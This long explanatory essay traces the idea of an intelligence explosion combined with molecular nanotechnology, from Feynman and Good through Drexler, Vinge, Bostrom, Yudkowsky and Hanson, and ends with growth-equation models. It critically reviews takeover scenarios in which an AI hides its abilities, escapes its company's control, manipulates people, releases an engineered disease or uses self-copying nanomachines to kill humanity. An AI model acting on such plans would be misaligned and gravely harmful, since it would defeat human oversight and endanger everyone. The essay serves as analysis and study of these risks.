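# Intelligence explosion and molecular nanotechnology: how humanity could be left behind

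## The scenario and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Molecular manufacturing, also known as molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, means making large products by guiding individual molecules into exact positions. Statisticians and computer scientists developed the first idea, and physicists and engineers separately developed the second. Since the 1980s, writers on the long-term future have often combined them because each seems to meet a need of the other. Molecular manufacturing would let construction keep up with fast invention, and AI would do the enormous amount of design that building at the scale of atoms requires.

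In the combined scenario, AI systems become good enough to take over the work of AI researchers. Each generation designs a more capable one, until the systems far exceed people in science and engineering. They design machines that build with atomic precision, and someone makes the first of these with existing tools. The machines then make copies of themselves, along with computers, solar panels, weapons and anything else the AI systems have designed. Eventually the whole system can repair and enlarge itself without human labour. Whether people have a future then depends on the goals of the system or its owners.

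### Building with atoms

The physical half of the scenario goes back to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In the published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) asked how small the laws of physics allow writing, computers and machines to be. His first example was fitting the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across, and if it were 25,000 times wider, its area would equal that of all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the text would fit if it were shrunk 25,000-fold. Each dot of a printed illustration would then still cover about 1,000 metal atoms, which is enough to form the dot.

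Text stored as code takes up far less room than pictures of pages. Feynman estimated that all the books in the world, some 24 million volumes, hold about 10^15 bits of information. At 100 atoms per bit, that information would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the smallest speck of dust the eye can see.

Feynman then turned from writing to manufacturing. Workers in nuclear plants already used remote-controlled hands to handle radioactive material. He imagined such hands operating a set a quarter of their size, which would make and operate a set a quarter of that size, and so on. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 of normal scale would contain less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe, so he thought a billion tiny factories could all work at once. Finally, he said that, as far as he could see, nothing in physics ruled out moving atoms one by one to where an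 engineer wanted them.

Feynman was making claims about what physical law permits, and he hedged them. He said that the arrangement of atoms has to be chemically stable. Building the series of ever-smaller hands would be "a very long and very difficult program", and at small scales parts would stick together, so that a nut would not drop off its bolt. He put no date on the control of single atoms, and he suspected that by then chemists would have found their own way to make any molecule, making the physicist's device useless. No machine in the talk copies itself without a human operator, and Feynman described no runaway process. He said that computers with millions of times more elements could make judgments, but he did not suggest that they would design the tiny machines.

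### Machines that design machines

The other half of the scenario, the intelligence explosion, dates from the same few years. I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963 and published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and that human intelligence would be "left far behind". This loop, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor that then does the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

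Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, which works only if it is already honest and cooperative enough to consult. Good offered no method for making it so.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody had any reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains in the usual way is easier. Good accepted this argument for a machine of ordinary ability, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design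 a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by gradually adding new equipment.

Good's argument is weaker than his word "unquestionably" suggests. If a machine designs machines better than people do, the next machine will probably be better still, but the improvements need not stay the same size or come faster each time. Each gain in intelligence might make the next one harder to find, and progress would then level off. Good also gave no generation time, which is how long one full cycle of improvement takes, such as designing, training and deploying the next AI system. The explosion he described could therefore last a weekend or a century.

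Good's paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He half-seriously valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, which another writer had put at £100,000 million or more. But he added that the value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He also guessed that others would have to learn to build on a small scale, perhaps with DNA, before anyone could design such a machine. He did not say what the machine itself might build, or how quickly.

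### The two ideas joined

Writers have worried since the 1910s that self-copying machines might displace living things, according to the reference work *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the worry a physical mechanism and tied it to AI. He described an "assembler", a microscopic device with an arm that takes molecules from a conveyor and presses them into place on a growing structure, following instructions on a tape. Making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules is called mechanosynthesis. Much of the later design work assumes parts made of diamondoid, a stiff material with a dense network of strong covalent bonds, as in diamond.

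"Nanotechnology" now often refers to materials science and small-device fabrication that have little to do with Drexler's proposal, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out in its 2015 notes on his work. "Molecular manufacturing" is therefore the safer term for what he proposed.

An assembler with enough supporting machinery could be a replicator, which is a machine or set of machines that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Living cells come close enough to this to show that some kind of molecular replicator is possible. Drexler calculated that an artificial one might copy itself about as fast as a bacterium.

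Drexler linked nanotechnology to AI through what he called design-ahead. Engineers can simulate a molecular machine long before anyone can make it, so designs will accumulate while the first assembler is still under development. When it works, years of stored designs could become hardware with "unprecedented suddenness". Drexler expected AI to add to these designs, and his evidence was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated designs, tested them in simulation and learned from the results. In 1981 Lenat and EURISKO entered a national war-game tournament with a fleet so strange that the other players laughed at it, and they won every round. They won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat credited the program with about 40 per cent of the work. Drexler expected its successors to design molecular machines, which would bring the first assembler sooner and make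 the advance that followed larger.

Assemblers would in turn build better computers. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and electronic switches outpace synapses by even more, so Drexler estimated that a brainlike electronic device would run roughly a million times faster than a brain. He pictured one as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts of power and discharging three tons of boiling-hot water every minute. Every ten seconds it would finish as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. The arithmetic is correct given that speed, but Drexler based the speed on a comparison of components and called the estimate crude.

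Thinking a million times faster helps little if every idea has to be tested in a slow laboratory experiment. Drexler replied that engineers experiment so much because bulk materials are unpredictable. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will crack after ten million bends. A product with every atom in a specified place should be more predictable, and AI systems with molecular machines could run a million small experiments at once. Both points are reasonable, but they presuppose that assemblers exist. They help much less with bootstrapping, which means getting from today's tools to the first working molecular manufacturing system, because at that stage materials are still unpredictable and experiments are still slow.

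Drexler was more confident about assemblers than about AI. He thought engineers could reach assemblers through protein design, using existing science, but that true machine intelligence would need new science and so lay "beyond firm projection". Instead, AI has advanced rapidly, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

Drexler's chapter on dangers covers both technologies. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, an accident that became famous as "gray goo". AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. Drexler added that preparation could avert both harms, and he thought AI might even help people control AI. In his letter in the 2006 edition, he dropped the free-living replicator because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. That weakens the case for an accidental plague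 more than it weakens the scenario, because a factory that can make the parts of another factory would still multiply if a person or an AI system ordered it to.

### Why docility stopped looking safe

Good's happy outcome depended on the machine being docile, and Drexler hoped to contain superhuman AI with rules or physical walls. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that neither would work. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he popularised the name "Singularity" for the event.

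Vinge used an analogy to argue against physical confinement. A prisoner is kept in a house with a narrow data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free him. The analogy is less persuasive where the jailers can check the advice before acting on it, as with a mathematical proof. Vinge also argued against built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people competing with one another would favour the rivals.

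He also described what would happen if his prediction were wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have powerful machines and a kind of golden age, but no runaway growth in intelligence.

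Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted attention from superhuman minds to self-copying technologies and the people who might misuse them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) made an argument that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines are dangerous because one could copy itself into many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would enable small groups or individuals to cause mass destruction.

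Joy also brought to a wide audience two accounts of how people could lose out without being attacked. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out after slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, though he added that governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The other account, which Joy quoted with some unease, came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski described people handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. When Joy put such worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would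 come gradually and people would get used to them. Kaczynski's account also assumes gradual change, so this answer does little to rebut it.

### What "left behind" can mean

Good's phrase "left far behind" described human intelligence. Applied to humanity, it covers outcomes that differ a great deal.

The machines, or whoever commands them, may kill people. Vinge considered physical extinction possible, and Joy's lone attacker is another example of this danger.

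People may instead survive while the machine economy grows so much larger and faster than the human one that nothing they do or want affects it. Kaczynski's dependent society is an example. Moravec's market starts the same way but ends in extinction. The first outcome could easily lead to the second, because people with no influence would survive only as long as the machines allowed it.

People may also be succeeded by beings that do not carry on what they value. Whether successors carry on those values matters because some thinkers welcome succession. The best that Vinge could ask for was that humans become their own successors, remember their roots, and treat kindly anyone who stayed unaltered. Even then, he wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly enlarged mind would have for the person it once was. Drexler argued that winning an evolutionary contest need not make the winners better than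 the losers by any standard except competitive ability.

### Five assumptions

The full scenario is a chain, and each link could fail separately.

1. AI research by AI systems accelerates sharply.
2. General molecular manufacturing is physically possible. "General" means able to make a wide range of products, including the parts of its own machinery, and not just a few special molecules.
3. AI systems or people can reach it quickly from present tools, with few slow experiments.
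4. The resulting machines multiply fast enough to outgrow human industry.
5. Whoever or whatever controls the machines does not keep humans in the future.

Three more terms relate to the fourth assumption. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as AI capability, the number of robots or industrial output, takes to double. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build and run all the machines that production needs. Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to yield as much energy as was used to build it. This limits growth because an industry that has to power its own expansion cannot keep doubling faster than its power plants can generate the energy used to build them.

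Only the second assumption concerns physical law alone. Drexler could be right about what is physically possible and wrong about how soon anyone will achieve it, and both questions are separate from how the machines' controllers would use them. The assumptions also make one another more likely. A far more capable AI would be more likely to find a short route to molecular manufacturing, so multiplying five probabilities, each estimated without regard to the others, would understate the chance that all five assumptions hold. That chance still cannot exceed the probability of the least likely assumption.

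In a rapid takeover, an AI system goes from software to its own atomically precise industry in months or a few years, after which humanity is dead or irrelevant. This requires all five, but slower or cruder versions need less.

Killing everyone does not require molecular machines, since an AI system or its owners might use engineered diseases or existing weapons. But an AI system that killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories would soon stop working unless automated industry had already replaced them. This would not limit a human attacker who did not care about surviving. Joy's accidental release requires replicators that can survive in the wild, but it does not require a runaway AI. It also fits the fifth assumption only loosely, because nobody controls the machines.

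Humanity could be outgrown without a sharp acceleration in AI research or any nanotechnology. Drexler pointed out in 1986 that ordinary factories, mines and generators would together form a replicator once robots could run them all. He cited a Fujitsu Fanuc plant that made 250 machines a month, including 100 robots, and whose machining section ran overnight with nobody on the floor. He expected assemblers to arrive before industry became fully automatic. If he was wrong about the order, an industrial explosion could begin with machines made of steel and electric motors, at a speed limited by how long those machines take to double their number.

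Succession, in which people willingly hand the world over to AI, requires the fewest assumptions. The AI would have to be capable enough, but it could arrive at any pace. The only assumption left to test would be whether it would preserve anything those people cared about.

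## Written scenarios of an AI with nanotechnology

A rapid takeover requires all five assumptions, and writers have worked out this version in the most detail. Nobody can test it by experiment, so they have argued for it partly with stories that describe, step by step, how an AI system kills people. A story with one workable route is enough to disprove the claim that software is harmless because it has no hands, but it is much harder to show that a takeover is likely.

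### Four takeover stories

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote an early and much-copied version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. His AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so one calendar week gives it more than 19,000 years of thought. The slowest part of any plan is waiting for people to do physical work, so the AI first looks for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world on a large scale and at its own speed. It designs molecular parts on a computer, has commercial laboratories make them, and gets an unwitting person to put them together. The resulting crude machines build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that all this would take about a week once the AI could do the design work. Molecular nanotechnology suited the purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts.

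Yudkowsky said the scenario was only one he had thought of, and he expected an AI to find another path if one was blocked. He used it mainly as a test for people designing AI. "Absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption", he wrote, meaning that an AI's design is faulty if it would hurt people once it had magical powers, whether or not it ever gets them. A designer can follow that rule without thinking the scenario probable. But Yudkowsky also concluded that the first AI to cross some threshold might determine the whole future, so its makers would have to get it right the first time. That conclusion depends on how likely a sudden jump in ability is. He thought such jumps likely, though he declined to give narrow confidence intervals and wanted plans that would still work if no jump came.

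Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, organised the story into phases in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In Bostrom's account, researchers build an AI that becomes better than they are at designing AI. It improves itself, hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. He repeated Yudkowsky's route to nanotechnology as an illustration. The AI might then use weapons that copy themselves, starting from a microscopic stock. Or it might ignore people, who would die as it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computers. Bostrom also mentioned that an AI could manipulate politics or hack existing weapons, but he expected these methods to be slower.

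He stipulated that the AI would not choose a plan so stupid that people today could foresee its failure. This is a fair assumption about a superintelligence, but it means that readers cannot use the story to test whether takeover plans work, because he ruled out the visibly failing ones in advance.

The most quoted version comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason about roughly as wide a range of subjects as people can. In this version, the molecular machines go on to make "diamondoid bacteria", which grow on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, and remain inside human bodies until everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own phrase, not a chemistry term, and chemists have raised serious objections to machines of this kind.

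*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology to illustrate how powerful an AI might be. For Yudkowsky, one sign of a dangerous AI is that it could build nanotechnology, and he argued that people would get no second try at controlling such an AI. He thought that a safe AI, to stop careless rivals, would have to do something about as drastic as using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He did not recommend this and offered it only as a measure of the power required. If nanotechnology turned out to be far out of reach, he would need other examples of both the threat and the remedy.

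*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a slower story. Its fictional AI, Sable, escapes its company's control and acquires money and human helpers. Sable still needs people to run power stations and chip factories, so it cannot kill everyone yet. Instead, it releases an engineered disease that kills many people. The survivors give AI more computing power to look for treatments, and they build robots to replace the dead workers. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent and builds molecular machines only after it no longer needs people.

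Nanotechnology has moved from the AI's first physical step in the 2008 scenario to nearly its last in the 2025 one. The book's online supplement argues at more length that molecular machines are possible, with living cells as its main evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on such machines. They do not expect events to follow Sable's path, but they argue that an ending can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

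That comparison shows that such knowledge is possible in general. But people can predict the melting because they have watched a lot of ice melt, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation. Chess is a closer comparison, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong program without foreseeing its moves. In chess, however, both sides start with equal pieces. A program that started without most of its pieces could lose to an ordinary player, and an AI with no factories, army or legal rights starts at a similar disadvantage.

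### The job nanotechnology does

Without the molecular machines, the AI in the 2022 story is a very clever program that depends on people for its power and chips, and making the chips requires mines, chemical plants and thousands of specialised suppliers. Machines that copy themselves from air and sunlight don't need this supply chain.

Nanotechnology also leaves people very little warning. An AI that wanted ordinary robot factories would have to buy land, order equipment and hire builders, which would take years and happen in full view. Microscopic machines could multiply unseen, and their first visible effect could be an attack.

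Yudkowsky also calls nanotechnology a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom used the same term when he wrote that a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal. People have calculated that certain molecular machines are physically possible. A superintelligence should be able to build machines at least as good as these, and probably better ones by methods nobody has thought of. On this view, finding a flaw in one design does little to weaken the argument, because the AI would use a better design.

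The argument is sound only if nanotechnology really is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do in the time available. A calculation that a finished machine would work sets a lower bound only on what technology could eventually do. The stories depend on a lower bound on what an AI could do next year, starting from the equipment in today's laboratories. If nanotechnology can't be developed that quickly, the defender must appeal to some unknown method that would work as well. Such a method may exist, but the detailed calculations that made the nanotechnology example persuasive would no longer support the argument.

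### Could one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had a debate that centred on supply chains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself very quickly, and they disagreed about whether a single project could do this and outgrow everyone else combined.

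Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Although the team had the right invention and plan, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

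Hanson thought futurists regularly underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead. A factory that could make anything, as Drexler imagined, would need to automate quality control, waste handling and error recovery, and manufacturers often do not know how they achieve the quality they do. He also saw no general tendency for production to become local. For bulk materials, a plant's output grows with its volume while the cost of its machinery grows more in line with its surface area, which favours big plants that ship their products.

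Yudkowsky's best reply was that a nanofactory "swallows its own supply chain". It can make its own parts and solar cells, so every improvement helps to produce the next. Engelbart's software ran on chips and electricity that other companies supplied, so he could not use his gains to improve either. Yudkowsky argued that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let even the Soviet Union conquer the world, because nobody there could make another one, but that a nanofactory with a library of finished designs might. Today a battery that performs 50 per cent better in a laboratory is a news item, because using it means building new factories. If everyone could rebuild their equipment at once, a rival's generals might have five minutes to respond to the same news.

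But Yudkowsky did not think that nanotechnology alone would give one group control of the world. He imagined a hundred groups racing to make self-copying machines, with the winner a week ahead. That lead might not be decisive, even though the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, because the winner would still have to design weapons or some other means of control for the machines to make. Self-copying would also develop gradually. A machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside, which would give rivals time to catch up.

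Yudkowsky's main doubt concerned debugging. He found the assumptions in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* suitably cautious, except the one that a failed component always fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes huge numbers of programmers to make the bits do what people want. He therefore accepted that many countries might reach nanotechnology together, with nobody gaining a sudden advantage.

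In his account, the balance breaks when the system does research as well as manufacturing. If researchers running as software work ten thousand times faster than humans, a fifty-minute lead is worth nearly a year of human work. His argument for a takeover by one project therefore rests mostly on AI. Nanotechnology adds to the leader's advantage by letting it turn each new idea into hardware at once.

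Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to world-beating in a week would have to grow more than 10^20-fold in its total capacity to do things, far beyond any precedent. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming this. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need a hundredfold to a millionfold improvement to reach nanotechnology. Most of the remaining growth would come after that. He added that his argument would also hold if the process took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. A two-year takeover is easier to believe than a one-week takeover, but it requires people to miss the danger, or fail to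 act on it, for much longer.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could build its first machines unnoticed. Hanson argued that this would be harder for an AI that relied on distant suppliers. Yudkowsky expected a clever AI to invent cover stories or pay bribes. Hanson replied that this only showed how much intelligence the story assumes. A week-old program whose only visible act was to place a small order, he said, already knows how to turn that order into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

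Yudkowsky also argued that AI projects had such different designs that they could hardly share improvements, so each project would keep its own gains. Since then, most leading language models have come to use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Hanson's prediction that information leaks would keep competitors closer together has so far fit events better. This is weaker evidence about an AI that does its own research, because such an AI could keep its discoveries secret. Yudkowsky later recast the speed dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as open questions about the returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

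### Long chains and many routes

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true, even though detailed stories feel more likely than vague ones. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding given the ones before it, the whole plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky warned of these "burdensome details" during the debate, while telling a story about nanotechnology himself.

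Yudkowsky also gave an example of the damage that specific details do. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009, including that most portable computers would have no keyboards, people would dictate most text, and cars would steer themselves on long-distance roads. With a month of 2008 left, Yudkowsky thought the list was going badly. He argued that Kurzweil had no way of knowing so many particulars, and warned against concluding that technology is naturally slow. Hanson added that scoring such a list fairly would require a probability for each prediction and someone else's forecasts for comparison. The takeover stories do not attach a probability to each step, so they could not be scored this way either.

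Defenders answer that the written route is only one of many, and that an AI needs just one to work. If there are five independent routes and each has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. This is a good answer to a critic who attacks a single step. Steps can also become easier. Critics of Yudkowsky's early story doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but in 2020 DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins. Designing a working factory is still a much larger task, and it is uncertain how much of it an AI could do without experiments.

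The routes are not independent. They all require an AI that is far more capable than its opponents, that nobody stops in time, and that has goals incompatible with human survival. Suppose the chance of all three conditions holding is 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five routes above succeeds is then about 20 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 30. These numbers are only illustrative, but most of the disagreement is about the shared conditions, and inventing another route would not settle it.

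The AI's motive is the easiest condition to leave out of these stories. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes a parody by Yudkowsky in which someone reasons that superintelligent machines could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what a machine will do from what it could do. Anyone who infers extinction from the power of nanotechnology makes the same mistake, unless they also argue that the AI would have a reason to cause it. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that it would, because an AI with almost any goal could use the atoms people are made of.

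Yudkowsky's own record also shows that the vividness of a danger reveals little about its probability. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would occur between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance of nanotechnology causing human extinction at 70 per cent or more, and he wanted to build friendly AI quickly to prevent it. No such catastrophe occurred. One failed forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster, and his later argument starts from AI rather than nanotechnology, but the failure does suggest caution about the dates and percentages that accompany such stories.

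### Could an AI do without it?

Many who expect disaster say their case would hold even if nanotechnology proved impossible. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter allowed for "other rapid infrastructure". *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later statement of the case, starts from AI that can do science and engineering in general and predicts that it will outperform people immediately or very quickly. Molecular machines are then only one of the things such an AI might invent.

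Each proposed substitute for nanotechnology can do only part of what the AI needs. An engineered disease can kill people but cannot repair a power station. Robots can repair one, but someone has to build them first, in numbers that would be hard to hide. An AI could use persuasion and stolen money to put existing industry to work for it, but it would still depend on the people who run that industry. Yudkowsky and Soares had to combine all of these so that Sable could do without humans.

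This dependence is a problem for the instant death of everyone in the 2022 story. Both sides can lose a conflict, as AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out, and the AI would probably have doomed itself. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

A careful AI would see this and wait, so the objection delays the takeover more than it prevents it. The delay still matters a great deal, because while robots gradually replace human workers, people can inspect the machines, notice missing money or computing power, and shut systems down. Rival AI systems may also appear. But companies may automate their factories for ordinary commercial reasons, and then the AI would only have to wait. The objection also does not apply to an AI that plans badly, or to one whose goal does not require it to survive.

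How long the AI must wait depends partly on how much computing it needs. An AI that could do a person's work on a single chip might run for years on a modest stock of hardware and build up its industry from there. An AI that needed huge data centres would also need chip factories, which are among the most complicated factories ever built.

The sudden-attack scenario also depends on the world being unprepared. If cruder molecular machines came first, people would have years to develop detectors and defences, with help from their own AI systems. Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that defence would keep up. He noted that guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion. He could also say that an AI working in secret might skip the cruder machines, or at least keep them hidden. But this would require the AI to make the whole advance quickly and alone, which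 Hanson disputed.

### What a story can prove

A scenario can show that a set of assumptions is coherent. Yudkowsky's 2008 story does this for the claim that an AI confined to a computer could affect the physical world, since people already make things to order for customers they never meet. Writing the steps down also exposes premises that a general argument can hide, so readers can examine each one separately. The story in which everyone dies in the same second requires the AI to be able to maintain its own hardware already. The Sable story doesn't require this, but it does require the AI to stay hidden for a long time and frightened people to respond to a plague by giving AI more power.

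Written scenarios may also influence the events they describe. Hanson worried that governments and companies would treat a technology as a total war if they expected others to do so, so he wanted people to discuss the possibility carefully. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably open to this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought AI was not, because one project might become able to take over even if everyone had cooperated until then.

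Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the 2008 chapter, opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. A coherent story makes that mistake easy, but other stories with the same beginning are just as coherent. In one, a security team notices the AI copying itself on the second day. In another, the first molecular machines jam and the AI spends ten years finding out why, while its owners replace it with a newer model. Which ending is more likely depends on how fast AI can improve itself, how hard the machines are to build and how closely people are watching, and a writer can choose all three to suit the plot.

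## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Good called an intelligence explosion unquestionable but did not say how fast it would happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one could take a week or two years, but they had no shared equation. Economists and AI researchers have since modeled the feedback loop mathematically, mostly with equations from economic growth theory. The first of the scenario's five assumptions is that AI research by AI systems will accelerate sharply. Researchers cannot tell from the equations alone whether it will, but they can see which quantities the answer depends on and have begun to estimate them.

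### The standard equation

Let A stand for how good AI systems are, on some numerical scale. In the simplest model, A improves at a speed that depends on its current level:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets the shape of the curve. Suppose A doubles. If r is 1, the speed of improvement doubles too, so A grows by the same percentage every year, like money at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so A keeps rising but by a shrinking percentage. (At r = 0 it rises in a straight line.)

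If r is above 1, the speed more than doubles. Each doubling of A then takes a fixed fraction of the time that the last one took. These times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2, so the curve goes vertical on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which is a narrower use of the word than Vinge's.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable on a particular date. A curve with a singularity can still describe part of a process well, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until their food runs low.

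### When AI supplies the researchers

The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was explaining economic growth, and his A was the level of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, which usually means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number raises the speed by about 62 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slow down. Jones attributed steady growth to a rising population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

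AI could make the number of researchers rise much faster. Suppose AI systems can do the whole of an AI researcher's job, and let A now measure how much of that work they do on a given amount of computing hardware, or "compute". If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The number of researchers is therefore C × A, where C is the compute they run on. Putting C × A in place of L gives

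dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent rises by λ because better AI supplies more researchers, and falls by β because new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Small differences in these numbers can determine whether A becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose λ is 0.7 and A starts at 1, growing at first at a continuous rate of 100% per year, which would multiply it by 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which becomes infinite after five years. If β is 0.9, then r is 0.8 and the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which keeps growing but remains finite at any given time.

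| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.7 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | no finite value | 148 | 32 |

After one year the three curves are so close that no existing measure of AI progress could tell them apart.

Many papers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but the numbers are not interchangeable. The example that blows up has an exponent of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.4. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

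### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler explosion, which Ord restates. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI takes over the research that keeps them doubling. After the first two-year doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and the fourth a quarter of a year. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

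Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before, and after 45 months computers are 16 times as fast. Only one doubling fits into the next three months, compared with infinitely many in Solomonoff's version. From then on computers become 16 times faster every year, which is very fast but still exponential growth. By the end of the sixth year they are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start.

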